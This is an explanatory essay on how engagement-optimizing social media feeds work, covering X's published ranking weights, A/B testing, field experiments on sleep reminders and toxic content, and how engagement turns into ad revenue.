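# Engagement-optimizing feeds: when the errors of a delegated algorithm profit the firm that deploys it

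## What is handed to a feed algorithm and who pays for its mistakes

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of an online service sees, usually by predicting what that user will do. On social media, its main product is the feed, the scrolling column of posts and videos that appears when someone opens Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube or X. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for platforms and policymakers, also applies the term to the systems behind search engines, streaming services and online shops, and includes accounts, groups and advertisements among the items that can be recommended.

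A large platform has to order posts afresh for every user at every visit, which no human editor could do. Even a hundred posts can appear in more than 10¹⁵⁶ different orders, according to testimony on ranking algorithms from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021). The firm therefore decides what it wants from its feed in general and leaves an algorithm to choose what each person sees next. Some of those choices turn out badly for users or for other people. The firm may lose by them too, or it may lose very little and earn money from them.

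### From newest-first to ranked feeds

Until September 2006, Facebook had no feed, and users visited one another's profile pages to look for news. The News Feed then gathered friends' updates on a single page. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* distinguishes three models for feeds. Early feeds followed a subscription model, in which users picked accounts and received their posts. Buttons for resharing and retweeting turned this into a network model, in which a post could travel from person to person well beyond its author's followers. In an algorithmic model, the software shows each user whatever it predicts that user will respond to, whoever posted it. Most platforms mix the three.

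The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Instagram wants to change your news feed* dates Facebook's ranked feed to 2009. By 2010 Facebook was ordering posts with a formula called EdgeRank, which moved a post up if the reader had recently interacted with its author or if it was a popular type, such as a photo, and moved it down as it aged. Engineers set the weight of each factor by hand. Machine learning soon replaced most of this manual work, and the software learned from past behaviour which kinds of post each user would respond to.

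Twitter and Instagram followed in 2016. Twitter began to put selected tweets at the top of the timeline, first for users who opted in and then for everyone who did not opt out. The company reported that people with the feature tweeted and retweeted more. It also wanted to satisfy advertisers, who had complained that their tweets got lost in the newest-first timeline, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *To keep the network growing, Twitter revamps people's timelines*. Instagram justified its change by saying that people missed on average 70 percent of their feeds, in *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016). When the ranked feed reached all users that June, Instagram cited more likes and comments as evidence of success, as Nieman Lab (2016) reported.

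TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, went further. Its users spend more than 70 percent of their time on the For You page, which an algorithm assembles from data on what each viewer has watched. That figure comes from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the U.S. government's claim that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, holds a monopoly. Meta responded to TikTok by adding Reels, short videos from strangers, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. By January 2025, content from friends took up only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spent on Instagram.

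In the court's account, better algorithms were one of several causes of this. Mobile networks became fast and cheap enough for video anywhere. Friend lists filled up with people users no longer knew well, and many users stopped posting in public and turned to group chats, which left Meta short of friends' posts to show.

In January 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published the code for its main feed, which now runs on an architecture taken from Grok-1, a language model built by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Newest-first order is now mostly an option. Facebook offers it under a separate tab, according to Meta's public description of ranking.

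### The decision and the objective

A newest-first feed involves very little delegation, because the firm writes a rule that fixes the order and anyone can work out in advance what will come first. With a ranked feed, the firm picks a quantity to maximise, and the software finds the order of posts that scores highest. A firm that hands over a decision this way is the *delegator*. Instagram became one in 2016, when it stopped sorting photos by time and began using predictions to order them.

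The quantity is usually *engagement*, which means measured user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Watching a video to the end counts, as does posting an angry reply. Firms have larger goals, such as revenue and users who keep coming back. But as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains, nobody has a good way to measure how showing one post to one person affects those goals. Firms can immediately record whether the user reacted to the post, so they use engagement as a proxy.

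The firm still chooses the algorithm's objective, and changing it can alter a whole site. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely a user was to click on them, and clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualised, spread across the site. The company then switched to expected viewing time, a decision no algorithm could have made. Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, compares feeds to cars because the business model drives the design of both, and the safest design is sometimes not the most profitable.

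Meta describes its objective more broadly, as making the app valuable to people in the long term. Facebook's ranking combines over 100 prediction models. Yet those that Meta lists as the most frequently used mainly predict behaviour, such as clicking, sharing and watching. One model uses surveys to estimate whether a user will find a post worth their time, but it belongs to a group that Meta uses less often.

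Researchers differ on how much control the choice of objective gives. The Knight essay argues that engineers have very little control over a feed's effects, because these arise from users, authors and software all reacting to one another. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called it a "natural pattern" that posts close to breaking the rules draw more engagement, but Moehring and colleagues reply that the prominence of such posts is a design choice. Both views can be right, because a firm may be unable to foresee what an objective will promote but can still look at what it has promoted and change the objective, as YouTube did.

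### Mistakes that cost the firm and mistakes that cost others

Nearly all of a recommender system's individual predictions are wrong. According to the Knight essay, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with little more than 5% on TikTok. When a recommendation misses, the user only has to scroll past it, but the firm loses a chance to earn revenue, so it has good reason to reduce these errors.

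A *delegation error* is a choice by the algorithm that leaves the people affected worse off than a choice made in their interest would have, whether or not the delegator also loses. Suppose the algorithm correctly predicts that a tired teenager will watch forty more videos at one in the morning, and shows them. Showing the videos was still a delegation error because it was bad for the teenager, even though the firm earned advertising revenue from it.

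Harm that falls on people other than the delegator is an *externalized cost*. Twitter produced a small example in 2016, when it began showing tweets out of sequence. Transport for London, which had been using Twitter for live travel alerts, complained that it could no longer deliver them reliably and cut back on the minor ones, as Fortune (2016) reported. The harm fell on the agency and its passengers. The more serious harms that critics attribute to feeds, to users' health and to public discussion, would also be externalized costs, though their size is disputed.

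The *internalized share* is the fraction of the total harm that returns to the delegator as lost customers, fines, damages or lost revenue. It includes, for example, the advertising income lost when an annoyed user closes the app for good. Instagram's ranking annoyed many people, and in 2018 the company made newer posts more likely to appear at the top again, according to Fortune (2018). A platform has some reason to notice when its feed annoys users, but much less reason to notice when a user misses a travel alert.

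### What users gain

Ranking solves a real problem. According to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*, a typical Facebook user in 2013 had about 1,500 possible stories a day, and the feed showed about 300 of them. By 2016, Instagram users were sharing 80 million photos a day. In a strict newest-first feed, newer posts from strangers and brands push down a close friend's news from last night, and the accounts that post most often take up the most room. Moehring and colleagues, who are critical of engagement ranking, also warn that chronological feeds reward spam-like posting and that users in experiments tend to switch back to the ranked version where they can.

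In its case against Meta, the government argued that the company let its apps get worse by neglecting posts from friends. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025), the court instead saw the turn to strangers' videos as a response to what consumers wanted. The judge, James Boasberg, wrote that he found it "impossible to believe" that consumers would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of a decade ago (quoted in Lima-Strong, *Key Excerpts*, 2025).

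This is good evidence that ranked feeds give people something they value, but weaker evidence on whether people are better off overall. The court had to decide whether Meta faced competition, so it did not need to add up harms to users or anyone else. Much of its evidence also concerned where people spend their time. Engagement-ranked feeds are designed partly to increase that time, so an increase is not enough to show whether people benefited.

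### A test for when harmful delegation pays

Four quantities are enough to separate the firm's interest from everyone's. Let G be the firm's gain from the delegation, H the total harm, B the benefit to everyone else, and s the internalized share, a number between 0 and 1. G, H and B are differences from what would have happened otherwise, for instance under a newest-first feed. The delegation pays the firm when

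G > sH

and it makes society worse off when

H > G + B.

The first condition omits B because the firm does not receive it. The second omits s because moving a cost from a user to the firm does not reduce it. Both conditions hold when G is between sH and H − B, a range that widens as s falls.

In a hypothetical case, a platform replaces its newest-first feed with one that maximises engagement, which raises its yearly profit by $100 million (G) before it bears any of the resulting harm. Users, authors and advertisers together gain $300 million (B) from finding things they want and reaching people who want them. The new feed also causes $500 million of harm (H) through lost sleep, fraud and harassment. The firm bears a tenth of that harm (s = 0.1), or $50 million (sH), through departing users and occasional settlements. It therefore still gains $50 million from the change, while society as a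 whole loses $100 million because the $500 million of harm exceeds the combined gain of $400 million.

If courts award larger damages and users become quicker to leave, s rises. When s reaches 0.2, the cost returned to the firm is $100 million, which cancels its gain. At any higher share, the firm would do better to drop the new feed or find a less harmful way of ranking.

The share also affects smaller decisions. At s = 0.1, a ranking change that prevents $10 million of harm saves the firm $1 million. If the change costs $2 million in lost advertising, a firm that considers only its profit will leave the feed as it is, although the change would prevent harm worth five times the lost revenue.

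However, setting s as high as possible would be a mistake. If the same feed did only $300 million of harm, society would gain $100 million from it, but at s = 0.5 the firm would face $150 million in returned costs and would drop it. This happens because the firm receives only part of the feed's benefit. Its interest matches society's when s equals G/(G + B), the fraction of the total benefit that the firm receives, which is one quarter here.

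For real feeds, G is the easiest quantity to estimate, because a firm can run an A/B test, showing random groups of users different versions of the product and comparing the revenue. Estimating H and B requires putting a price on things like an hour's sleep or news of an old friend, and much of the argument over social media is really about how large H and B are. A feed can also leave society better off in total while seriously harming a small group of users, which the totals don't show.

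Zillow, an American property company, used an algorithm to help set the prices at which it bought houses. When the estimates were too high, Zillow owned the houses it had overpaid for, so its internalized share was close to 1. It closed the house-buying business in 2021.

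## How a feed decides what to show

When someone opens the For You tab on X, the software builds a new feed from a few thousand candidate posts. X publishes the code that does this, so outsiders can follow the steps. The January 2026 release replaced a 2023 version that, as the trade site Social Media Today noted, X had promised to keep current but never did. An update in May let outsiders run the main stages from start to finish, and another on 13 August revealed the numerical weights X gives to different kinds of engagement.

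### Gathering the candidates

According to the documentation that X (2026) released in May, the software first fetches the user's recent likes, replies and other engagement, along with the list of accounts they follow. It then collects posts from two main sources. A program called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from followed accounts. Another, called Phoenix, searches posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

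Phoenix has too many posts to examine each one closely at every visit, so it narrows them down with a quick comparison. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Someone who keeps watching football clips ends up with an embedding that produces high totals for other football clips.

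Filters then remove posts that the user wrote or has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, posts that contain muted words, and posts that are too old.

### Predicting and scoring

For each remaining post, a larger model predicts how likely the user is to respond in various ways. The May documentation lists 15 responses, including liking, replying, watching, following the author and reporting the post. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about 60. X says the system is free of "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning that engineers no longer tell the model what makes a post relevant.

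The software then combines the predictions into one number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

The model supplies the probabilities and the firm sets the weights. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade article on the August release, lists the main weights.

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
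| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Ordinary share | 2 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights in this table multiply the probability that the viewer will take each action, not the number of people who have already taken it. X's developers added a note the next day to clarify this, because many people took the table to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so the report term typically subtracts less than half as much as the like term adds.

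The 2023 code gave replies much more weight relative to likes. CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics at New York University, relayed a reading of the code's documentation in which a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. By that reading, a reply was worth 54 likes, compared with ten in August 2026.

Outsiders can see from X's published code how it combines its predictions, but they can't look up what the working model predicts for a given user and post. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI questioned whether releasing part of the code would bring clarity, because the role of the Grok model in ranking remained unclear. The August release included the code that trains the ranking model, but with synthetic data for experiments.

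### How a weight can promote an insult

Suppose the software must choose which of two posts to show a user. Post A is a holiday photo, and post B is an insult aimed at a group the user dislikes. The firm gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a share 5.

| | Like | Reply | Share | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (photo) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
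| Post B (insult) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.24 |

Post B's first score is 0.08 × 1 + 0.06 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.78, more than twice the photo's. If the firm cuts the reply weight to 1, the photo ranks higher, with 0.26 to Post B's 0.24. The order flips at a reply weight of 1.4. Real probabilities are much lower than these, but dividing all of these by the same number wouldn't change the order.

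A feed can promote insults even if nobody at the firm decided that it should. The firm might count a reply as worth ten likes, perhaps because conversation keeps a site lively, and insults draw replies. Facebook made this kind of decision in 2018, when it gave comments more weight.

X has had the same problem. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the main reason people saw ragebait, posts designed to provoke anger. 404 Media, a technology news site, quoted him as saying that X knew angry replies were leading people to see more ragebait. X had responded in July by favouring friends. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reported that X also began to rank friends' replies higher in comment sections.

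According to JOPR, the main change in the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making that weight four times as large, though Bier called it a "15x boost" for a friend's post. The bonus applies to original posts when the author and the user follow each other.

Under X's August weights, the insult scores 0.285 if it comes from a stranger, after the 25 percent discount X applies to accounts the user doesn't follow. A friend's photo would have scored 0.17 before the boost and scores 0.32 with it, so it now outranks the stranger's insult. But if a friend posted the insult, the boost raises its score much more, from 0.38 to 1.28.

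The negative weights also offer some protection. If the model predicted just a 0.4 percent chance that the viewer would tap "not interested" on the stranger's insult, and no chance for the photo, the insult would rank below the photo even without the friend boost. This helps when the viewer finds the insult unpleasant, but does little when the viewer enjoys the quarrel. The formula also leaves out the harm to the people the post insults, which is an externality. Their reactions would affect this viewer's feed only indirectly, through later training or moderation.

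X has since tried to deal with posts written to attract replies. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick describes code from early December 2026 that labels such posts and gives them no credit for predicted replies. Mick is one user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, and he could not confirm that the last switch was on. If it is, a labelled insult from a stranger would lose most of its score.

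### What happens after the sum

JOPR describes several adjustments that engineers wrote by hand to change the order the scores alone would produce. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5 percent of its score, the third keeps 43.75 percent, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25 percent. One post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around fifteenth place so the system can measure how people respond to it. Another adjustment spreads out similar posts.

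The software selects 50 posts and runs a final check for spam, violence and other problems. This check can drop a post or put it behind a warning, and it applies 26 more rules to posts from strangers than to posts from accounts the user follows. When a spam detector wrongly hides a post, it does less damage if the user never asked to see that post. About 35 posts reach the screen.

Ads go into the feed last. The default program separates posts that brands would accept next to their ads from those they wouldn't, and it can reorder the feed so that ads appear only beside acceptable posts. Advertisers who dislike the posts around their ads can take their money elsewhere, so the firm itself bears this cost of a bad post and has written code to avoid it.

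### Viewing time and surveys

Most people scroll through a feed without liking or replying to anything, but their viewing time still gives the firm a signal. That signal is especially clear on short-video apps. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large Chinese platform, similar to TikTok, on which each video fills the screen and starts automatically. The user has to watch it or swipe it away, so the platform gets at least a brief response to every recommendation. It predicts viewing time, likes and shares, and weights these predictions according to its business goals.

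X is moving in this direction. In its August code, each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October, Elon Musk said that X was developing models to predict more accurately viewing time and whether users finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

Counting viewing time would probably help a long, thoughtful post that people read to the end but rarely answer. It would also help anything people find hard to look away from, because viewing time is recorded the same way whether they enjoyed it or regretted it. The European Commission has objected to using viewing time as a signal.

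Surveys can separate the two cases because they ask users what they want (their stated preference). Moehring and colleagues count survey answers, purchases and long comments as clearer evidence of what people want than clicks, likes or passive scrolling. Long comments may not be clearer evidence, given X's trouble with angry replies. Firms collect few survey answers, so they have to train a model to predict the rest. X's feed can show a survey in its twelfth slot, but does so only some of the time.

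### A/B tests as a second optimizer

The ranking model searches for posts that raise the score. The firm's product teams search more slowly, for versions of the app that raise a target metric. A team with an idea, such as a new weight or a brighter notification badge, runs an A/B test. The team launches the change if the metric rises and usually drops the idea if it falls.

The result depends heavily on the metric. According to Moehring and colleagues, platforms reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and investors reward companies that deliver large audiences to advertisers. When usage is the metric, twenty launches that each add half a percent to viewing time together add more than 10 percent. Each change may look harmless, and no one has to write a rule to keep people on the platform longer, but visits still lengthen because the changes that would shorten them never launch.

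Giving the ranking model a better objective is not enough if the company uses a different measure to decide which changes to launch. Suppose a team gives survey answers more weight in the ranking formula, and users report liking their feeds better but spend 1 percent less time on the app. If the company judges the team by time spent, the new formula will probably never launch.

X's code shows signs of this kind of tuning. Antipov notes that some settings for promoting new authors vary between experimental groups. Platforms also change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute observed of the 2023 code. Mick recorded several such changes in 2026. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" tap was −43.2 in August. It rose by exactly 10 percent twice, to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, and reached −55.72 in early December.

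The larger penalty for unwanted posts appears to favour the user, but the weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty measured in likes fell from about 86 to 79. X adjusts the weights often but hasn't explained which metric guided either change, so their purpose is unclear.

A firm could run the same tests with better metrics. Moehring and colleagues propose long holdout experiments, in which some users go without design changes for at least 12 months while the firm tracks how they fare. The comparison would show the combined effect of many small launches and could catch harms that take months to appear. They want platforms to run such experiments continuously, publish the totals and let independent auditors check them.

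Even a year-long test can miss harm, because it compares users with one another. If a new formula leads politicians to write angrier posts, users in both groups will see those posts, and the comparison will miss much of the harm. It will also miss harm to people who don't use the app.

### Learning from its own choices

What a user does in a feed affects what it shows them next. If someone replies to an insult, the model predicts that they are more likely to reply to similar posts, and the feed shows them more of those. Moehring and colleagues point out that ranking also encourages people to shape their posts to get more engagement, so it affects what people post as well as the order in which posts appear.

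The loop can also hide what people like. If the model underestimates someone's interest in gardening, it rarely shows them gardening posts. They then have few chances to show their interest, so the data seem to confirm the low estimate. X's promotion of little-known authors partly addresses this by showing people posts whose appeal is uncertain.

Luo and colleagues traced what appears to be such a loop in a randomized experiment on a Chinese platform with over 400 million daily users, who spend an average of 1.8 hours a day on it. To discourage late-night viewing, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to bed.

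From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform assigned 10 percent of its users to a treatment group. For these users, it added a small bonus to the sleep reminders' scores between 1 and 5 a.m., and removed the bonus once a reminder had appeared. The other 90 percent got the normal ranking. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from each group.

The reminders increased late-night use instead of reducing it. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Only 18.5 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, against 2.3 percent of the control group, so the estimated effect on those who saw one because of the bonus is far larger, an increase of about 93 percent in late-night use.

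The bonus affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos a user receives in a day, or 0.25 percent of the feed. But after the campaign ended, total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks before the effect faded, and late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders gave the recommender system information it had lacked. Some users liked celebrity videos more than their feeds reflected, and when they responded to a reminder, the system began to recommend more entertainment. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9 percent larger than in the control group, and the shares for anime and sports were also larger. The share for books was 2.4 percent smaller, and the share for current affairs was 1.3 percent smaller.

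The researchers did not observe the system retraining, so this explanation is an inference, but they have some good evidence for it. Categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the experiment gained the most recommendations, as one would expect if the system had revised its estimate of users' tastes. Viewing of live streams, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, did not change. That makes it less likely that the celebrities simply made people like the app more, though Luo and colleagues can't rule that out.

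Other results fit less well. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6 percent in share after the campaign, much less than games. The researchers expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates lean that way, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance. A lasting habit of staying up later might also explain part of the shift in content, since the platform uses the time of day to rank videos.

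The evidence for the increase in use is stronger than that for the explanation, because the platform assigned users at random and the two groups were alike beforehand. If anything, the comparison may understate the increase, because the system learns from all users together, and some of what it learned from the treatment group could have changed the control group's feeds.

A team that launched whatever raised viewing time would have kept the sleep reminders because they raised it, even though their stated purpose was the opposite. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately run similar campaigns to discover interests their models have missed, but acknowledge that this conflicts with using the campaigns to protect users' well-being. Their data cover what people watched and for how long, but not how they slept or whether they were glad to have stayed up.

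## How engagement becomes revenue

Most people pay nothing to use Facebook or Instagram. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in revenue, or 98 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta places ads between posts and videos, so a user who keeps scrolling sees more of them. Its ad revenue is the product of four numbers:

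ad revenue = users × time per user × ads per unit of time × price per ad

A feed that holds people's attention gets each user to spend more time on it. The firm chooses how many ads to show in that time (the ad load), and advertisers set the price of those ads by bidding in an auction.

### What 5 percent more viewing time is worth

Meta doesn't publish its ad load or the total time people spend on its apps, but its quarterly figures are enough to calculate ad revenue per daily user. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports $59.4 billion in ad revenue for the quarter and 3.60 billion people who used at least one of its apps on an average day in June. That comes to $16.50 per daily user for the quarter, or about 18 cents a day.

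Over the year to that quarter, the number of ads shown rose by 14 percent and the average price by 12 percent. Together, these increases give growth of almost 28 percent, close to the 27 percent Meta reported. Daily users grew by 3 percent, so the average user saw about 11 percent more ads. Meta attributes the increase in ads to both higher engagement and changes to its ad load, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

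If time per user rose by 5 percent while the number of users, the ad load and the ad price stayed the same, Meta's revenue would rise by $3.15 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level of sales, or $12.6 billion a year. Profit would rise by somewhat less, because delivering more video costs money. The ad price might also fall, since advertisers would have more space to choose from. A 2 percent drop would shrink the revenue gain to about $1.8 billion a quarter.

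Even small increases in engagement are valuable at this scale. Meta described one update to Reels in 2026 as its largest ranking improvement in a single release, and the update raised Instagram sessions by 0.15 percent. If time on all of Meta's apps rose by that much, the same arithmetic would give about $95 million in added revenue a quarter.

### Better posts and better ads

Meta uses machine learning both to rank posts and to choose ads. Better post ranking raises revenue mainly by keeping people on the app. Better ad targeting raises the value of each ad, and can do so even if people spend no more time on the app.

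Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that better recommendations had raised time spent that quarter by 5 percent on Facebook and 6 percent on Instagram (Axios, *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat*, 2025). A year later, Meta said that time on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage, largely because of better recommendations, and that video time on Facebook had grown by 9 percent. These statements are weaker evidence than an A/B test because they are the company's own explanations of year-on-year growth, which also reflects new users and other changes.

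Meta said that improvements to its models had increased ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3 percent and conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) by 15.7 percent. An advertiser who gets more sales from each ad can afford to bid more for it.

Both routes matter to Meta's growth. In 2025 the number of ads shown rose by 12 percent and the price per ad by 9 percent, according to Meta. In the third quarter of 2026 the number rose by 10 percent and the price by 14 percent. These figures don't isolate the effect of an algorithm, because user numbers and ad load also affect how many ads people see, and Meta partly credited the economy and exchange rates for higher prices earlier in the year. EconoTimes noted that Meta did not specify how much of its revenue growth came from AI.

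The two uses are also becoming harder to separate. Meta's ad models learn from what people do in their feeds, so longer visits give them more data, and the company is building models to recommend posts and ads together. Still, a firm that can raise its ad prices through targeting can grow without lengthening visits. That growth can also harm users, since an ad that converts well may be a scam.

### An experiment that hid toxic posts

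None of this shows that harmful posts earn money. In experiments during the 2020 US election, people spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when they got a chronological feed, but switching feeds changes everything the user sees. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, ran a more direct test by removing toxic posts and leaving the rest of the feed alone.

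In July 2022 the researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads aimed at English-speaking adults in the United States who were using desktop computers. The recruitment materials did not mention toxicity. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies from 391 participants for six weeks, and hid nothing from the other 351.

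An algorithm estimated the fraction of human raters who would find each text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid any text that scored above 0.3. "Women are not as smart as men", for example, scored 0.63. Hiding a post typically took less than half a second, and the next post moved up to fill the gap.

The extension removed 6.6 percent of the content the three platforms sent these users and cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73 percent. The platforms' algorithms did not adjust in response and continued to send both groups equally toxic content.

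| Change caused by hiding toxic content | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | −9.2% | no clear change | −6.8% |
| Ads seen | −27% | −5.7% (weak evidence) | not measured |
| Ad clicks | −19% | −20% | not measured |
| Visits to comment sections | −24% | −13% | not measured |

On Facebook, the number of ads users saw fell much more than the time they spent. Facebook puts ads between posts, so ad views depend on how many posts a user scrolls past, and that number fell by about a quarter. Time spent is therefore only a rough guide to revenue, because a user can stay almost as long and see far fewer ads.

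The researchers estimated that Facebook and Twitter lost $440 in total over the six weeks, at 2022 prices. Most of the loss was Facebook's, which charged about $6.72 per thousand ads in the United States. At that price, showing a user 2.3 fewer ads a day costs Facebook about 1.5 cents. That is a small sum, but Meta's worldwide revenue is only 18 cents per user per day.

Some of the lost attention went to competitors. Treated users spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on 38 related websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. The posts they wrote were also less toxic, by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter.

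The experiment covered only a small group of heavy desktop users, and the result for overall engagement is less certain when the researchers calculate the margin of error more cautiously. The experiment also had no comparison group for which the extension hid an equal number of harmless posts, so part of the drop could come from interfering with a feed tuned to each user's tastes.

The researchers answered this last objection with a separate survey experiment on 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18 percent, although they earned nothing extra for doing so. Curiosity about toxic posts seems to be part of the explanation.

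### Whether users were better off

People who use an app less once toxic posts are gone may have enjoyed those posts, or may have disliked them but been unable to resist the arguments below them. So the researchers looked for measures of welfare other than time spent.

Survey participants said how much money they would want for reading similar posts in future. They tended to want more for a hateful post than for a comparable neutral one, which suggests that the hateful post made them worse off, although the evidence was weak. Swearing made no significant difference to the amount, and participants found a post with swearing more entertaining than the clean version. In the browser experiment, hiding toxic content had no clear effect on well-being or on what people would pay to keep the extension, but only about half the participants answered those questions.

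A later experiment points the other way. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, used a similar extension with 664 desktop users, some of them during the 2024 US election campaign. After six weeks of filtering, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse in the treated group than in the control group, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms was about 12 percentage points higher. The researchers valued the loss at about $158 per person. They suggested that users might have felt worse because they were lonelier and could no longer compare themselves favorably with ruder people.

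This result makes it hard to assume that whatever raises engagement must harm the viewer. Toxic posts may still be harmful, because the experiment measured only the people reading an insult and not the people it was aimed at. The result also suggests that the firm's revenue is a poor measure of welfare. In the earlier experiment, Facebook lost about 65 cents per user over six weeks, a tiny amount compared with $158. If the effect on users is anywhere near $158, whether it helps or harms them matters far more to society than the ad revenue does.

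### A platform where filtering cost nothing

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomized trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who join under their real names. Each trial covered 100,000 users. In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid offensive comments after someone had reported them. Most views had already happened by then, so views of those comments fell by only 12 percent. In the trial that began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent.

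Neither trial found a significant change in visits, in posts read or written, or in ads viewed. Grüning and Katsaros conclude that filtering may be a low-risk way to hide offensive content. If so, the firm would lose little by making its feed safer.

But Nextdoor had very little to filter. In the second trial, roughly one in every 1,700 posts viewed by users without the filter was offensive. Counting comments as well, the filter removed about one view in a thousand, compared with one in fifteen in the browser experiment. Nextdoor's filter also used a stricter threshold for offensive content, 0.7 instead of 0.3.

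The trial could also have missed a commercially important loss. Ad views fell by nearly 5 percent relative to the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Because some people use Nextdoor far more than others, the trial could reliably detect only a drop of roughly 10 percent or more. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since toxic content can earn money on a platform that shows a lot of it but have little effect on revenue where it is rare.

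In the browser experiment, engagement fell most among people whose feeds had already been more toxic than average. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) found a similar pattern on a platform it calls TipTop, where some users saw random posts instead of the algorithm's choices. These users shared 20 percent fewer toxic posts over a month, and those with the greatest interest in such posts shared 34 percent fewer. Toxic posts made up only 3 percent of all shares in the control group, so a platform could earn little from them overall and still depend on them to keep a minority of its users.

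### When longer visits stop paying

The estimate of $12.6 billion for 5 percent more time assumes that an extra minute is worth as much as the average one, which is often untrue. In the browser experiment, users saw about 36 ads per hour on Facebook and 25 on Twitter, and Facebook charged nearly four times as much for each. An hour on Facebook was therefore worth about 24 cents in advertising, compared with about 4 cents on Twitter. The value of time also varies across Meta's own apps and markets. The company told investors in July 2026 that rapid growth in ads from "lower-monetizing surfaces and regions" had held back its average ad price. A ranking change that draws people from a part of the app with many ads to one with few can raise viewing time but lower revenue.

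Advertisers can also refuse to appear near toxic posts. To offset the revenue lost by hiding toxic content, ad prices would have had to rise by 37 percent on Facebook, but by only 6 percent on Twitter. So a modest reaction from advertisers could cancel out what Twitter earned from toxic posts.

Twitter's ad prices fell after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and many advertisers said they were worried about their brands. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that the average price per thousand ads dropped from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then recovered to $2.23 in 2024. They take this as a sign that advertisers' reaction may be small. The 61 percent fall was large but brief, and other causes may have contributed. Average prices also leave out advertisers who stopped buying, so revenue could have stayed low after prices recovered.

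Boycotts are also limited because an advertiser mostly cares about the posts next to its own ad. X's feed code can move ads away from posts that brands dislike, so the company can keep those posts without losing the advertiser. Advertisers may not even notice a problem. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite 2024 research that found advertisers were unaware of misinformation near their ads.

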